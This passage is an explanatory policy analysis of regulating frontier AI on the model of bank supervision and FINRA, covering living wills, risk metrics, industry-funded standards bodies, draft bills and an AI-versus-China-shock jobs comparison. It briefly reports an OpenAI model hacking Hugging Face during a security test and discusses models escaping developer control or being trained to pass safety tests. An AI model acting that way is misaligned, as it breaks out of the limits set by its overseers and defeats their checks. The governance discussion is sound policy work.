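Large banks must also write plans, called living wills, for how the authorities could wind them up without a public rescue. Mehta's AI version is a plan for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model. Writing it would also force companies to find out who depends on the model. Anthropic's early safety policy included commitments to pause, Mehta notes, but the company replaced them in 2026 with roadmaps and risk reports. New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* addresses a company's financial failure instead. It would automatically turn a systemically important AI provider that fails into a public utility, funded by levies on the industry.

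An AI living will would have to cover both bankruptcy and dangerous models. If a developer goes bankrupt while hospitals are benefiting from its model, the authorities need to keep the model running. If a model is dangerous, they need to stop it, even if its developer is profitable. Banks' living wills are designed for insolvency, so they offer more guidance on bankruptcy than on dangerous models.

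### What would play the part of capital?

Capital buffers are the centre of bank regulation and the hardest part to translate. A bank's capital is, roughly, what it owns minus what it owes. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $95 billion of debts has $5 billion of capital, so it can lose $5 billion before its creditors lose anything. Because some assets are riskier than others, regulators use a weighted ratio:

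capital ratio = capital ÷ (*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …),

where each *a* is the value of an asset and each *w* is its risk weight. A riskier loan has a higher weight and requires more capital. Both halves of the ratio are in money, as are the losses that capital has to absorb.

Nobody has an agreed unit of loss for AI. Mehta offers three measures to guide how strict the controls on a model should be. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

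*ECAR* = *C* × *A* × *R*.

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach into other systems. Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A model trained with 10²⁶ calculations that had an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would score 4 × 10²⁵.

The next measure, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model fail. Hours count for more when the testers are independent and when they have fuller access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by a fully independent team count as 1,000 if the team can examine the model's internals, but only 200 if it can only send questions and read answers. An Alignment Robustness Score rates how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A model with a high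 ECAR or poor results on the other measures would face more audits, tighter isolation or slower deployment.

These measures could help an official decide which model to examine first, but they do not absorb losses. A thousand hours of testing may prevent an accident, but they cannot pay for the damage if one happens. The ECAR score is an adjusted quantity of computation, and no one knows how much harm a given quantity can cause. Reach is also difficult to determine in advance. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model hacked the technology company Hugging Face during a security test in 2026. Mehta would set a minimum reach for highly capable models even when developers have isolated them. That seems wise after this incident, but the choice of minimum would be a guess.

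Companies would also have reasons to manipulate the scores, as banks did by choosing convenient assumptions in their own risk models. Under the latest Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, a bank that calculates its own risk-weighted assets must use a figure at least 72.5 percent as large as the one from a standard formula. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Mehta proposes standard tables for autonomy and reach to serve the same purpose. The bank rule works because auditors can check the underlying assets, and Mehta concedes that they would have no comparable balance sheet to check for AI capability.

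Regulators may also require banks to hold more capital when lending across the economy grows unusually fast. Mehta would likewise tighten AI controls when capabilities advance quickly and relax them when progress slows. The regulator would use a public index as a starting point for each decision. Given how fast AI has progressed in 2026, the controls on companies would have been relaxed little so far.

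As a more literal substitute for capital, governments could require developers to hold reserves or buy insurance against damage to other people. This could work for fraud losses or a few days of disruption, where courts can put a price on the harm. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect developers. But it would do little for a catastrophe whose damage exceeds the company's value, or for harm that money cannot repair. In those cases, controls that keep a model contained matter more than reserves.

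### Two international proposals

In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran Inflection AI, made an early attempt to apply the financial model to world politics. They called for "technoprudentialism", a mandate to identify and reduce risks to global stability without stifling innovation. They rejected nuclear arms control as the general model because AI systems are much easier to copy than weapons and belong to private companies.

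Their plan had three parts. A scientific panel, modelled on the UN's climate panel, would establish the facts. The United States and China would limit the spread of dangerous systems, partly by monitoring chips and data centres, which kept some of the methods of nuclear governance. A Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, would look for weaknesses and coordinate the response to AI crises. It would work directly with large technology companies, much as financial regulators work with the biggest banks.

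The board would need more power than the FSB, on which it is modelled. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted it to be able to take down an extremely dangerous AI model that someone had uploaded, or to direct national authorities to do so. The FSB coordinates national authorities, which decide what to put into law. In *Technoprudentialism* (2023), Eurasia Group hoped that such governance could sit "above" geopolitics, as it thought macroprudential governance largely did. Yet Bremmer and Suleyman described the United States and China as treating AI as a zero-sum contest, and neither country would readily let an outside body remove one of its models. Bremmer and Suleyman's plan is also at odds with bank-style size tiers, because they thought that AI safety depends on the worst-governed country or company, which would make exemptions for small developers risky.

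Shlomit Wagman also prefers finance to nuclear arms control as an analogy for AI governance, but she starts from efforts against money laundering. She led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. She argues that nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities and tests that others could verify, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure already spread around the world.

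The FATF approach sets shared standards, sends experts to judge whether countries meet them, and penalises those that don't. It publishes lists of poor performers, and foreign banks may treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Wagman says the system changed behaviour at scale without decades of treaty ratification, and that more than 120 countries have adopted its framework for cryptocurrency. For AI, she wants governments to agree on broad norms and turn them into criteria about outcomes, since technical requirements would be obsolete within months. Panels from the public and private sectors would assess both companies and states. Those that complied would gain trust and market access, and the rest would face rising costs. She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential but thinks a wider group such as the G20 must support it.

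Her experience makes her a credible source on how the system works, but she helped design it and has a stake in its reputation. The number of countries that adopt a standard also doesn't measure how much crime it prevents. Her model seems best suited to misuse. Banks check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments, and AI companies could likewise check identities and report customers who seem to be preparing an attack. The model is less helpful for a sudden failure, because expert reviews of whole countries take months and happen years apart. A separate American proposal would give daily supervision to a private body like the one that regulates brokers.

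### Andrew Bailey's letter to the G20

AI could cause a financial crisis whether or not AI companies resemble banks, which gives financial officials a more direct reason to worry about it. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bankers as chair of the FSB on 28 August 2026, before a meeting in Asheville, North Carolina (Vasques 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*).

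Bailey's most immediate concern was that frontier models could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks and so undermine confidence across the financial system. Many jurisdictions, he wrote, "do not have the protocols in place" to manage how companies develop, release and deploy these models. He asked governments to prioritise support for safe release. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports that he also told financial firms to prepare for failures that hit several of them at once, and to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal" (machines with nothing installed). American banks had already met about one AI model in April.

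The letter separately warns about share prices. According to the FSB's (2026) summary, investors' growing use of borrowed money, together with high valuations and optimism about AI, could make a market correction worse.

The FSB's emphasis had shifted since October 2025, when Bailey wrote mainly about banks' own use of AI, including their dependence on outside suppliers and weak oversight of models, according to the FSB. By August 2026 he was asking for action before a model reaches any bank. He was writing to finance ministries and central banks, which were not well placed to take that action because they do not usually decide whether a developer may release a model. They can make banks improve their defences, and the European Central Bank had told eurozone banks to submit plans by 31 October, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

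### Objections and replies

Critics of the financial comparison can point out that financial regulators, its model for AI oversight, missed the build-up to the 2008 crisis. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, the chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that he expected the damage from risky mortgages to stay contained. When Lehman failed, six months after the rescue of Bear Stearns, Congress still had not given anyone the power to wind up an investment bank. Supporters reply that the disclosure rules adopted after 2008 were meant to help regulators see such risks earlier. That is a reasonable answer for banks, but AI regulators would start much further back. Mehta acknowledges that measuring how banks depend on each other took decades of reporting, and that the equivalent AI measurements do not yet exist. The 2008 crisis is therefore stronger evidence for emergency powers than for early warning.

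Another complaint is that the rescue helped financial firms far more than homeowners. The government supported the firms with trillions of dollars in loans, guarantees and purchases of securities. According to Ramzanali, 10 million Americans lost their homes and nearly 9 million lost their jobs. Household wealth fell by 26 percent, or $17 trillion, and Black and Hispanic families lost a larger share of their wealth. Defenders of the rescue answer that households would have lost even more if banks had stopped paying out wages and savings. This is a good argument for keeping banks open, but it doesn't explain why homeowners received so much less help.

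Ramzanali wants Congress to prepare for a collapse in AI investment. He opposes bailouts for AI companies and says that any relief for firms should give the public something in return, such as shares in them. He would also expand unemployment insurance and turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud. The case for protecting households applies to other AI emergencies too. A plan that keeps a failed company's service running while its shareholders take the losses would avoid part of what went wrong in 2008.

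The most serious objection is that a central bank can create money but not technical understanding. Much of what the financial system lacked in 2008 was money, which the Federal Reserve could supply within a day. If criminals are using an AI model to break into hospitals, a loan to its developer won't help, because officials need people who understand the model. Governments have begun to hire them. Mehta counts Britain's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation as early counterparts to the expertise inside central banks. But the American center has no mandate to make companies report incidents, so its specialists may know what information they need but lack the authority to obtain it.

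Mehta also accepts that AI has no lender of last resort, or any comparable tool to use after a dangerous system has spread. A government that copied only the buffers, tests and tiers would have the preventive measures of financial regulation, which are largely a response to the failures of 2008, but not the emergency powers that regulators used within a day of Lehman's collapse.

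## Supervising AI companies the way brokers are supervised

One proposed remedy for governments' shortage of technical staff is to let the AI industry pay for its own inspectors, as American stockbrokers do. The brokers' inspectors work for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that is funded by the industry and makes and enforces rules for it under government supervision. Such a body is called a self-regulatory organisation. In the summer of 2026, several heads of AI companies and the US Treasury took an interest in a "FINRA for AI".

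### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It licenses the people who sell securities, monitors daily trading for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). With few exceptions, brokerages that deal with the public must join, and roughly 3,000 firms belong.

After FINRA's staff draft a new rule and its board approves it, FINRA files the rule with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. Most substantive rules take effect only if the SEC approves them. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide but can take up to 240 for a difficult rule. It can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules without waiting for a proposal (quoted in Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*).

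FINRA examiners inspect the firms. If they find a violation, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm, and can bar individuals from the industry. Expulsion is the harshest penalty because most brokerages can't stay in business without membership. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, a record at the time. Firms can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

The SEC used to have less control. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". In 1938 Congress extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change what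 the private bodies did.

### The order, the essay and the Treasury plan

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early government access to AI models. A developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

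The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers two days is still within the framework. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order states that it authorises no compulsory licence or permit. It would give officials no power to stop the release, even if they found a dangerous capability in those 30 days.

Six weeks later, on 14 July, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, made a stronger proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for a Standards Body modelled on FINRA, with federal oversight and funded mostly by industry. Thomas had already proposed a version in April, and Google had adopted the structure in a June policy paper.

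Under Hassabis's plan, the body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous skills in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. It would revise the tests perhaps every quarter. Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", any frontier model, foreign or domestic, open or closed, would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger seemed great enough.

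Hassabis does not say who would decide when the tests are ready to become compulsory. He also ties the requirement to market deployment, so it may not cover models that a company uses only internally. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described a board with an independent majority that included winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In his essay, he writes only that the board "includes" independent experts and open-source representatives. The independent majority, which could protect against industry control, is therefore mentioned only in the interview.

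The Treasury-backed plan came to light three days after the essay, according to a chronology by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom are former government AI officials. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, and the president had not yet seen it. Bloomberg's sources left unclear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. There was no public text to check their account against.

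In a useful departure from FINRA, Wall Street firms would reportedly help set the standards alongside the AI companies. Banks have to defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks, so they would have reason to object to weak tests.

Many of the companies that the new body would regulate welcomed the idea. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, among the supporters. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also praised it. Their support makes a voluntary start more likely, but it also gives critics grounds to ask what the companies expect to gain.

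### Staff, money and a public regulator

The comparison with FINRA assumes that the government lacks the people and speed to supervise AI itself. This is hard to dispute when it comes to pay. Thomas says a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. The law professor Kevin Frazier also argues that existing government systems can neither detect the risks nor judge the companies' precautions, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). But the government does not lack expertise in every area. Its laboratories know more about nuclear weapons than any AI company does, and much of that knowledge is secret, so Hassabis wants them to help with the tests that bear on national security.

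It is less certain that this arrangement would be fast. A private body can write a test faster than an agency can, but if every new test needed approval on the SEC's timetable, a 240-day review would take longer than two of Hassabis's quarterly update cycles. A law could avoid this delay by having the public regulator approve the general rule and letting the private body change individual tests without further approval. The regulator would then be trusting the private body with the tests that determine whether a model passes.

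The industry can afford to pay. At Thomas's figure, 100 engineers would cost $100 million a year before computing costs. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover developers that train large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. If five companies each spent $1 billion on research, the engineers would cost them 2 percent of their research budgets. But each company would then supply a fifth of the salaries, and could threaten to withhold its share as long as payment was voluntary. Thomas would therefore put a levy on the companies that sell computing power, within limits set by Congress, so that everyone who uses AI shares the cost.

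The last assumption is that a strong public regulator oversees the private one, and the comparison is weakest on this point. The SEC had existed for four years when Congress authorised the brokers' association, but Hassabis would start the AI body on a voluntary basis, before any agency had SEC-like powers over it.

Thomas considers which agency could take the SEC's role. The SEC itself has unmatched experience with self-regulatory organisations, but it lacks the technical staff and secure facilities to judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon. A new agency could take years to set up. He prefers the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, and would turn its testing staff into a regulator separate from the department's standards institute. The choice is sensible because the center already has the expertise, but Congress would have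 to give it a regulator's powers.

The Cato essay proposes dividing the job among agencies instead. A private body for cyber risks would answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks would answer to the health department. The Commerce office would set a minimum standard for both. Each agency would at least understand the danger it was supervising. But a model that can write malware and design pathogens would need two sets of examiners, and some risks, such as a model evading its developer's control, belong to no existing department.

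### Who controls the board

Large companies could use a private regulator to protect themselves from the public, smaller rivals or both. They might write easy tests, or set the threshold for membership where it suits them. Thomas takes this danger seriously and wants the public regulator to control the threshold. He would give independent members a majority of two or three seats on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from industry. If the board wrote no rule on a subject, or a poor one, the public regulator could write its own.

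His method of choosing the independent members is less reassuring. A candidate would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independents. This would keep out people who know nothing about AI, but it would also let the companies reject anyone likely to be a nuisance.

Thomas also expects rivalry to help, because each developer will want the body to scrutinise its competitors. FINRA's history gives reason to doubt this. In the early 1990s, competing dealers on the Nasdaq market avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many stocks, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and profitable. Two academic economists pointed out the pattern in 1994. In 1996 the SEC censured NASD, the dealers' own regulator, for failing to police the dealers, and NASD had to accept a public majority in its governance. In 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to allow an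 industry majority again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026).

The SEC stepped in and imposed reforms in 1996, which is a good argument for having a public regulator above the private one. But the public regulator doesn't always catch what the private one misses. Both examined Bernard Madoff's firm before his fraud collapsed in 2008, and neither uncovered it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, concludes that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow part in governing AI but cannot replace public oversight. The record supports this conclusion, provided that the public overseer has enough expertise of its own to know when the private one is failing.

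### Private power and the Constitution

American courts generally allow private bodies to help with regulation only if public officials keep the final say. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court applied this limit to FINRA's power to expel firms, finding that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. A private body that could keep an AI model off the market would have at least as much power over a company as one that could expel it.

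Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, goes further and argues that FINRA is unconstitutional. The Constitution prescribes how officials with real executive power take office, usually through the president and the Senate, and nobody at FINRA was appointed that way. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which made this argument in a court brief in 2026, so he writes as an advocate. Congress and the courts have let FINRA and its predecessor operate for more than eighty years. Still, he identifies a real tension in Thomas's design. Presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, and Thomas counts it as an advantage that they could not dismiss the private board. Morgan argues that the Constitution forbids putting executive power beyond the president's control in this way.

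The usual reply is to leave the testing to the private body and give the public agency every decision that forces a company to do something. The Cato essay recommends roughly this. It is probably the safest arrangement legally, but when a developer disputes a failed test, the agency still needs people who can tell which side is right, and it has trouble hiring them.

Appeals are also harder to handle for AI developers than for brokers. The SEC can still close a brokerage that keeps trading while it appeals, but a regulator gains little by winning a case if the developer has published a downloadable model during the appeal. A law would have to require the developer to wait for the decision before publishing, and set a short deadline for that decision so that a mistaken test doesn't delay the company for months.

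### Few firms and unsettled tests

If FINRA expels a brokerage, customers can still choose from thousands of others. Thomas would begin with developers whose models took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, a level only a handful of models on the market had reached. With so few members, banning one company's model would send business to its competitors, whose representatives might sit on the board. Independent board members would therefore have to make such decisions without them.

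A small group of companies could also agree on a slowdown more easily than 3,000 brokers. But an agreement among competitors to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so Thomas wants Congress to create a safety exception. Until then, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can shield participants from antitrust liability.

The tests are a deeper problem. A FINRA examiner can check whether a broker kept customers' money separate from the firm's own, as the rules require. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI model is safe. Hassabis proposes developing the first tests in consultation with the companies and later having the body write secret ones, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Supporters can reasonably say that standards improve with use, and that a voluntary period is the time to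 find out which tests work.

The American electricity grid offers a precedent for starting with voluntary standards. Its reliability body, now a self-regulatory organisation under a federal energy regulator, relied on voluntary compliance for decades. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people. Congress provided for binding standards in 2005, and they took effect in 2007. The grid therefore moved from voluntary to binding standards, as Hassabis has in mind for AI, but only after a disaster, and the change took nearly four years from the blackout.

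### Anthropic's draft bill

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had preferred a different precedent, the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wanted a federal agency with the power from the first day to block a model's release. The draft bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress, published by Politico on 16 October 2026, is much weaker.

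Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators. It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer and its users (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

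Private evaluators would examine the companies and their models. They would register with Commerce but need no licence, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objects that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. This happened in finance before 2008, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. A ban on fees tied to the result wouldn't remove the incentive to be lenient, because an evaluator that fails too many models might not get the next contract.

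Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. A slow assessment would therefore never breach the deadline, and the same is true of the international deadline for reporting outbreaks.

Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Involving a judge could prevent arbitrary decisions like the one in June, when the government imposed export controls with no established procedure and Anthropic lost the use of its best models overnight. The draft also avoids the constitutional problem of giving a private body public powers. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day, so going to court need not be slow. The greater obstacle is evidence, because Commerce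 would need its own experts to show that a catastrophe was imminent. Hashim adds that the draft does not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress.

The draft would also override some state laws on AI safety. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had opposed this unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. After the criticism, Anthropic said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Still, Hashim says the draft has better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment than the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates that bill to 23 July and lists independent audits and incident reports among its requirements.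 Unlike Anthropic's draft, the bill would set licensing requirements for the evaluators.

| Scheme | Who tests or inspects | Who pays | Who can stop a firm or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | FINRA's examiners | Member firms | FINRA, subject to review by the SEC and courts |
| June 2026 executive order | Federal agencies | Government | Nobody, under the order itself |
| Hassabis's Standards Body | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Mostly industry | Nobody at first; later, a failed test would bar a model from the US market |
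| Treasury-backed plan | An independent regulator under the SEC | Not public | Not public |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private evaluators without licences | Companies may pay | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Hassabis had hoped the Standards Body would be working before the end of 2026, but in early December there was no sign that it would be. The administration had circulated a draft executive order over the summer to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

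Congress had not moved much faster. By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were preparing a safety bill. Sources said it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Newsquawk later relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. Under the June order, developers could still choose whether to show their models to the government early.

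## AI as globalisation

People who compare AI with globalisation expect AI to make services cheaper for almost everyone while a minority lose their livelihoods, with no single day that forces a government to act. Trade with China followed this pattern. Factories in the American Midwest and South closed one after another for years, while shoppers everywhere paid a little less for shoes and toys. Legislators never came under the sort of pressure that followed Lehman's failure, when falling share prices pushed Congress to rescue the banks within 18 days.

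On this view the worst of the harm was avoidable, because the country could afford to compensate the losers. Suppose cheaper imports save each of 100 households $500 a year, while one of them loses a job that paid $40,000. Together the households are still $10,000 better off, so a tax on the gains could replace the lost wage in full. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) attributes this argument to the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who made it in 1939. But the worker gets nothing unless a government arranges the transfer, and people who save $500 have little reason to campaign for it. The United States had a tax system that could collect the money and, from 1962, an aid programme meant to pay it out, but the programme paid out very little.

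Supporters of the comparison want governments to act earlier on AI than they did on globalisation. The Australian political researcher Kos Samaras argues in *From globalisation to AI*, published in Pearls and Irritations, that if governments wait until the damage shows up in the data, the political backlash will already have begun.

### The China shock

Economists use the term "China shock" for the concentrated job losses in rich countries, above all the United States, that followed the rapid rise of Chinese imports in the 1990s and 2000s. China opened its economy further to foreign trade and investment in 1992. The United States granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3.1 percent in 1991 to 17.6 percent in 2015 (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, *On the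 Persistence of the China Shock*, 2021). Its share of the American market levelled off around 2010.

Critics of trade tend to blame the American decisions of 2000 and 2001. *You Autor Know*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, says that trade had already begun to accelerate in the 1990s because of China's own reforms. If so, American officials had less control over the surge in trade than over what happened to the workers.

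Economists had expected those workers to find other jobs fairly easily. "We thought we could handle moving a couple of million manufacturing workers," Gordon Hanson told Planet Money, the American economics programme. The first major estimates of the damage came in 2013, from Hanson and his co-authors David Autor and David Dorn. They compared local labour markets, the areas within which people live and commute to work. An area's exposure is

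*s*₁*m*₁ + *s*₂*m*₂ + …,

where each *s* is the share of local workers in one industry and each *m* is the growth in Chinese imports relative to the size of that industry's American market. A town with a fifth of its workers in furniture, where imports grew by 30 percent of the market, would have an exposure of 6 points from furniture alone. Because imports can also rise when Americans simply buy more, the economists used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the growth that came from China itself.

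In 2021 they extended the study to 2019 and found no recovery in manufacturing employment in the most exposed areas, nine years after the import surge had levelled off. A fall in the overall employment rate accounted for about 86 percent of the lost manufacturing employment, so most of the adjustment took the form of people not working.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025), in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, then tracked places and people separately. Many of the places recovered. By 2013, new jobs in shops, clinics, schools and restaurants had made up for the number lost in factories, although about two-thirds of the net job growth up to 2019 was in the lowest-paid third of jobs. The new jobs went largely to young people, immigrants and women. Most of the original factory workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their earnings grew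 more slowly, and others stopped working. They also became less likely to move away, contrary to what economists had predicted.

The import surge peaked about nine years after China joined the WTO, and the first major estimates of its effects appeared after twelve. But slow research explains only part of the failure. Congress had known since at least 1962 that trade would put some people out of work, and it expanded its aid programme in 2009 partly because of Chinese imports. Congress underestimated how many people would need help and for how long.

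### How many jobs were lost

Estimates of the American job losses vary mostly because they cover different years and count different kinds of job. VoxDev's *The rise of China and the future of US manufacturing* gives the narrowest estimate, 560,000 jobs between 1999 and 2011, which includes only direct losses in industries that competed with Chinese goods. The 2013 research put the loss at about 1.5 million manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007. Cato Institute's *China Shock* takes its figure of 982,000 from the same research but starts in 2000. The 2025 essay by Autor and colleagues gives 1.5 million to 2 million for 2000 to 2007, and also draws on later work that tracks job losses at the suppliers of struggling factories.

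The figure of 4 million American manufacturing jobs lost to China probably comes from a misreading. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘The gains will be substantial’*, writes that China accounted for 59.3 percent of the losses between 2001 and 2019, "about 4 million jobs". But 4 million is roughly the entire fall in manufacturing employment over those years, so China's share would be about 2.4 million.

Manufacturing employment fell by 2.68 percentage points as a share of the working-age population, and Autor and colleagues attribute 1.59 points of this, or 59.3 percent, to Chinese imports. That percentage is a share of the fall in the employment rate, not strictly a share of jobs. With census data they get 50.9 percent, or about 2 million jobs. Two million is therefore a reasonable round number, though the true figure could be higher or lower. The method compares more exposed areas with less exposed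 ones, so it is better at showing where the losses fell than how many jobs the country lost.

### The Economic Innovation Group's comparison

*AI versus the China Shock*, a June 2026 paper from the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, uses this history to argue that AI will probably do less damage than Chinese imports did. Between 1991 and 2007, 82 percent of Americans worked in industries with no measured exposure to Chinese imports, and another 14 percent worked in industries with modest exposure. The remaining 5 percent or so, about 6 million people, worked in industries where Chinese imports grew by at least 15 percent of output. In footwear, imports grew by 77 percent of output.

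No comparable measure exists for AI, so EIG counts the tasks in each occupation that AI could help a worker finish in half the time or less. The share of American workers in highly exposed occupations is under 1 percent if 90 percent of an occupation's tasks must meet that standard, and 27 percent if only half must.

| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | Exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of American workers | About 5 percent | Under 1 percent to 27 percent, depending on the cutoff |
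| High-school education or less | More than half | 17 percent (broadest group) |
| Advanced degree | 6 percent | 18 percent (broadest group) |
| Among the top third of earners | About a third | 43 percent (broadest group) to nearly two-thirds (narrowest) |
| Exposure of the ten most exposed areas | 5.8 times the average | 1.2 times the average |

The education and pay of the exposed workers matter because the China shock hurt some workers more than others. Over the following 16 years, low-wage workers in the most exposed industries earned less than similar workers elsewhere. The total gap was about 1.2 times their initial annual earnings, or $36,000 for someone who started on $30,000 a year. The highest-paid third lost almost nothing, because they could move to other firms and industries before the layoffs.

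Geography matters because a local economy can absorb only so many job losses at once. Americans lose about 30 million jobs a year through layoffs and business closures, and most find other work. If the China shock's few million losses had been spread evenly across the country, they would have been a small part of this normal turnover. Instead, towns lost their main employers, and local shops lost customers. EIG expects AI's effects to be spread much more evenly.

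### How far education protects workers

The exposure measure comes from human reviewers and an early version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in March 2023. EIG chose it because it covers what AI could do, including with extra software, and not just what companies had already automated. But the measure dates from 2023, before today's agents existed. Even on the slower of Shumer's two estimates, a doubling every seven months, the length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown more than sixtyfold since GPT-4's release. Some occupations that fell below the 50 percent cutoff then would probably exceed it now.

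A job can be exposed to AI without being lost. If AI halves the hours needed to draft a contract, and lower prices lead clients to order three times as many contracts, law firms will need 50 percent more hours. If clients order only 20 percent more contracts, firms will need 40 percent fewer hours. EIG acknowledges that nobody knows what share of a job's tasks AI must take over before the job is at risk.

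The argument about education is weaker than the one about geography. Well-paid workers escaped the China shock because most of the economy did not compete with Chinese factories, so an engineer at a failing television plant could find work in another industry. A graduate who loses a job to AI will look first for other office jobs, which are the most exposed to AI, and a degree helps much less if those jobs are disappearing too.

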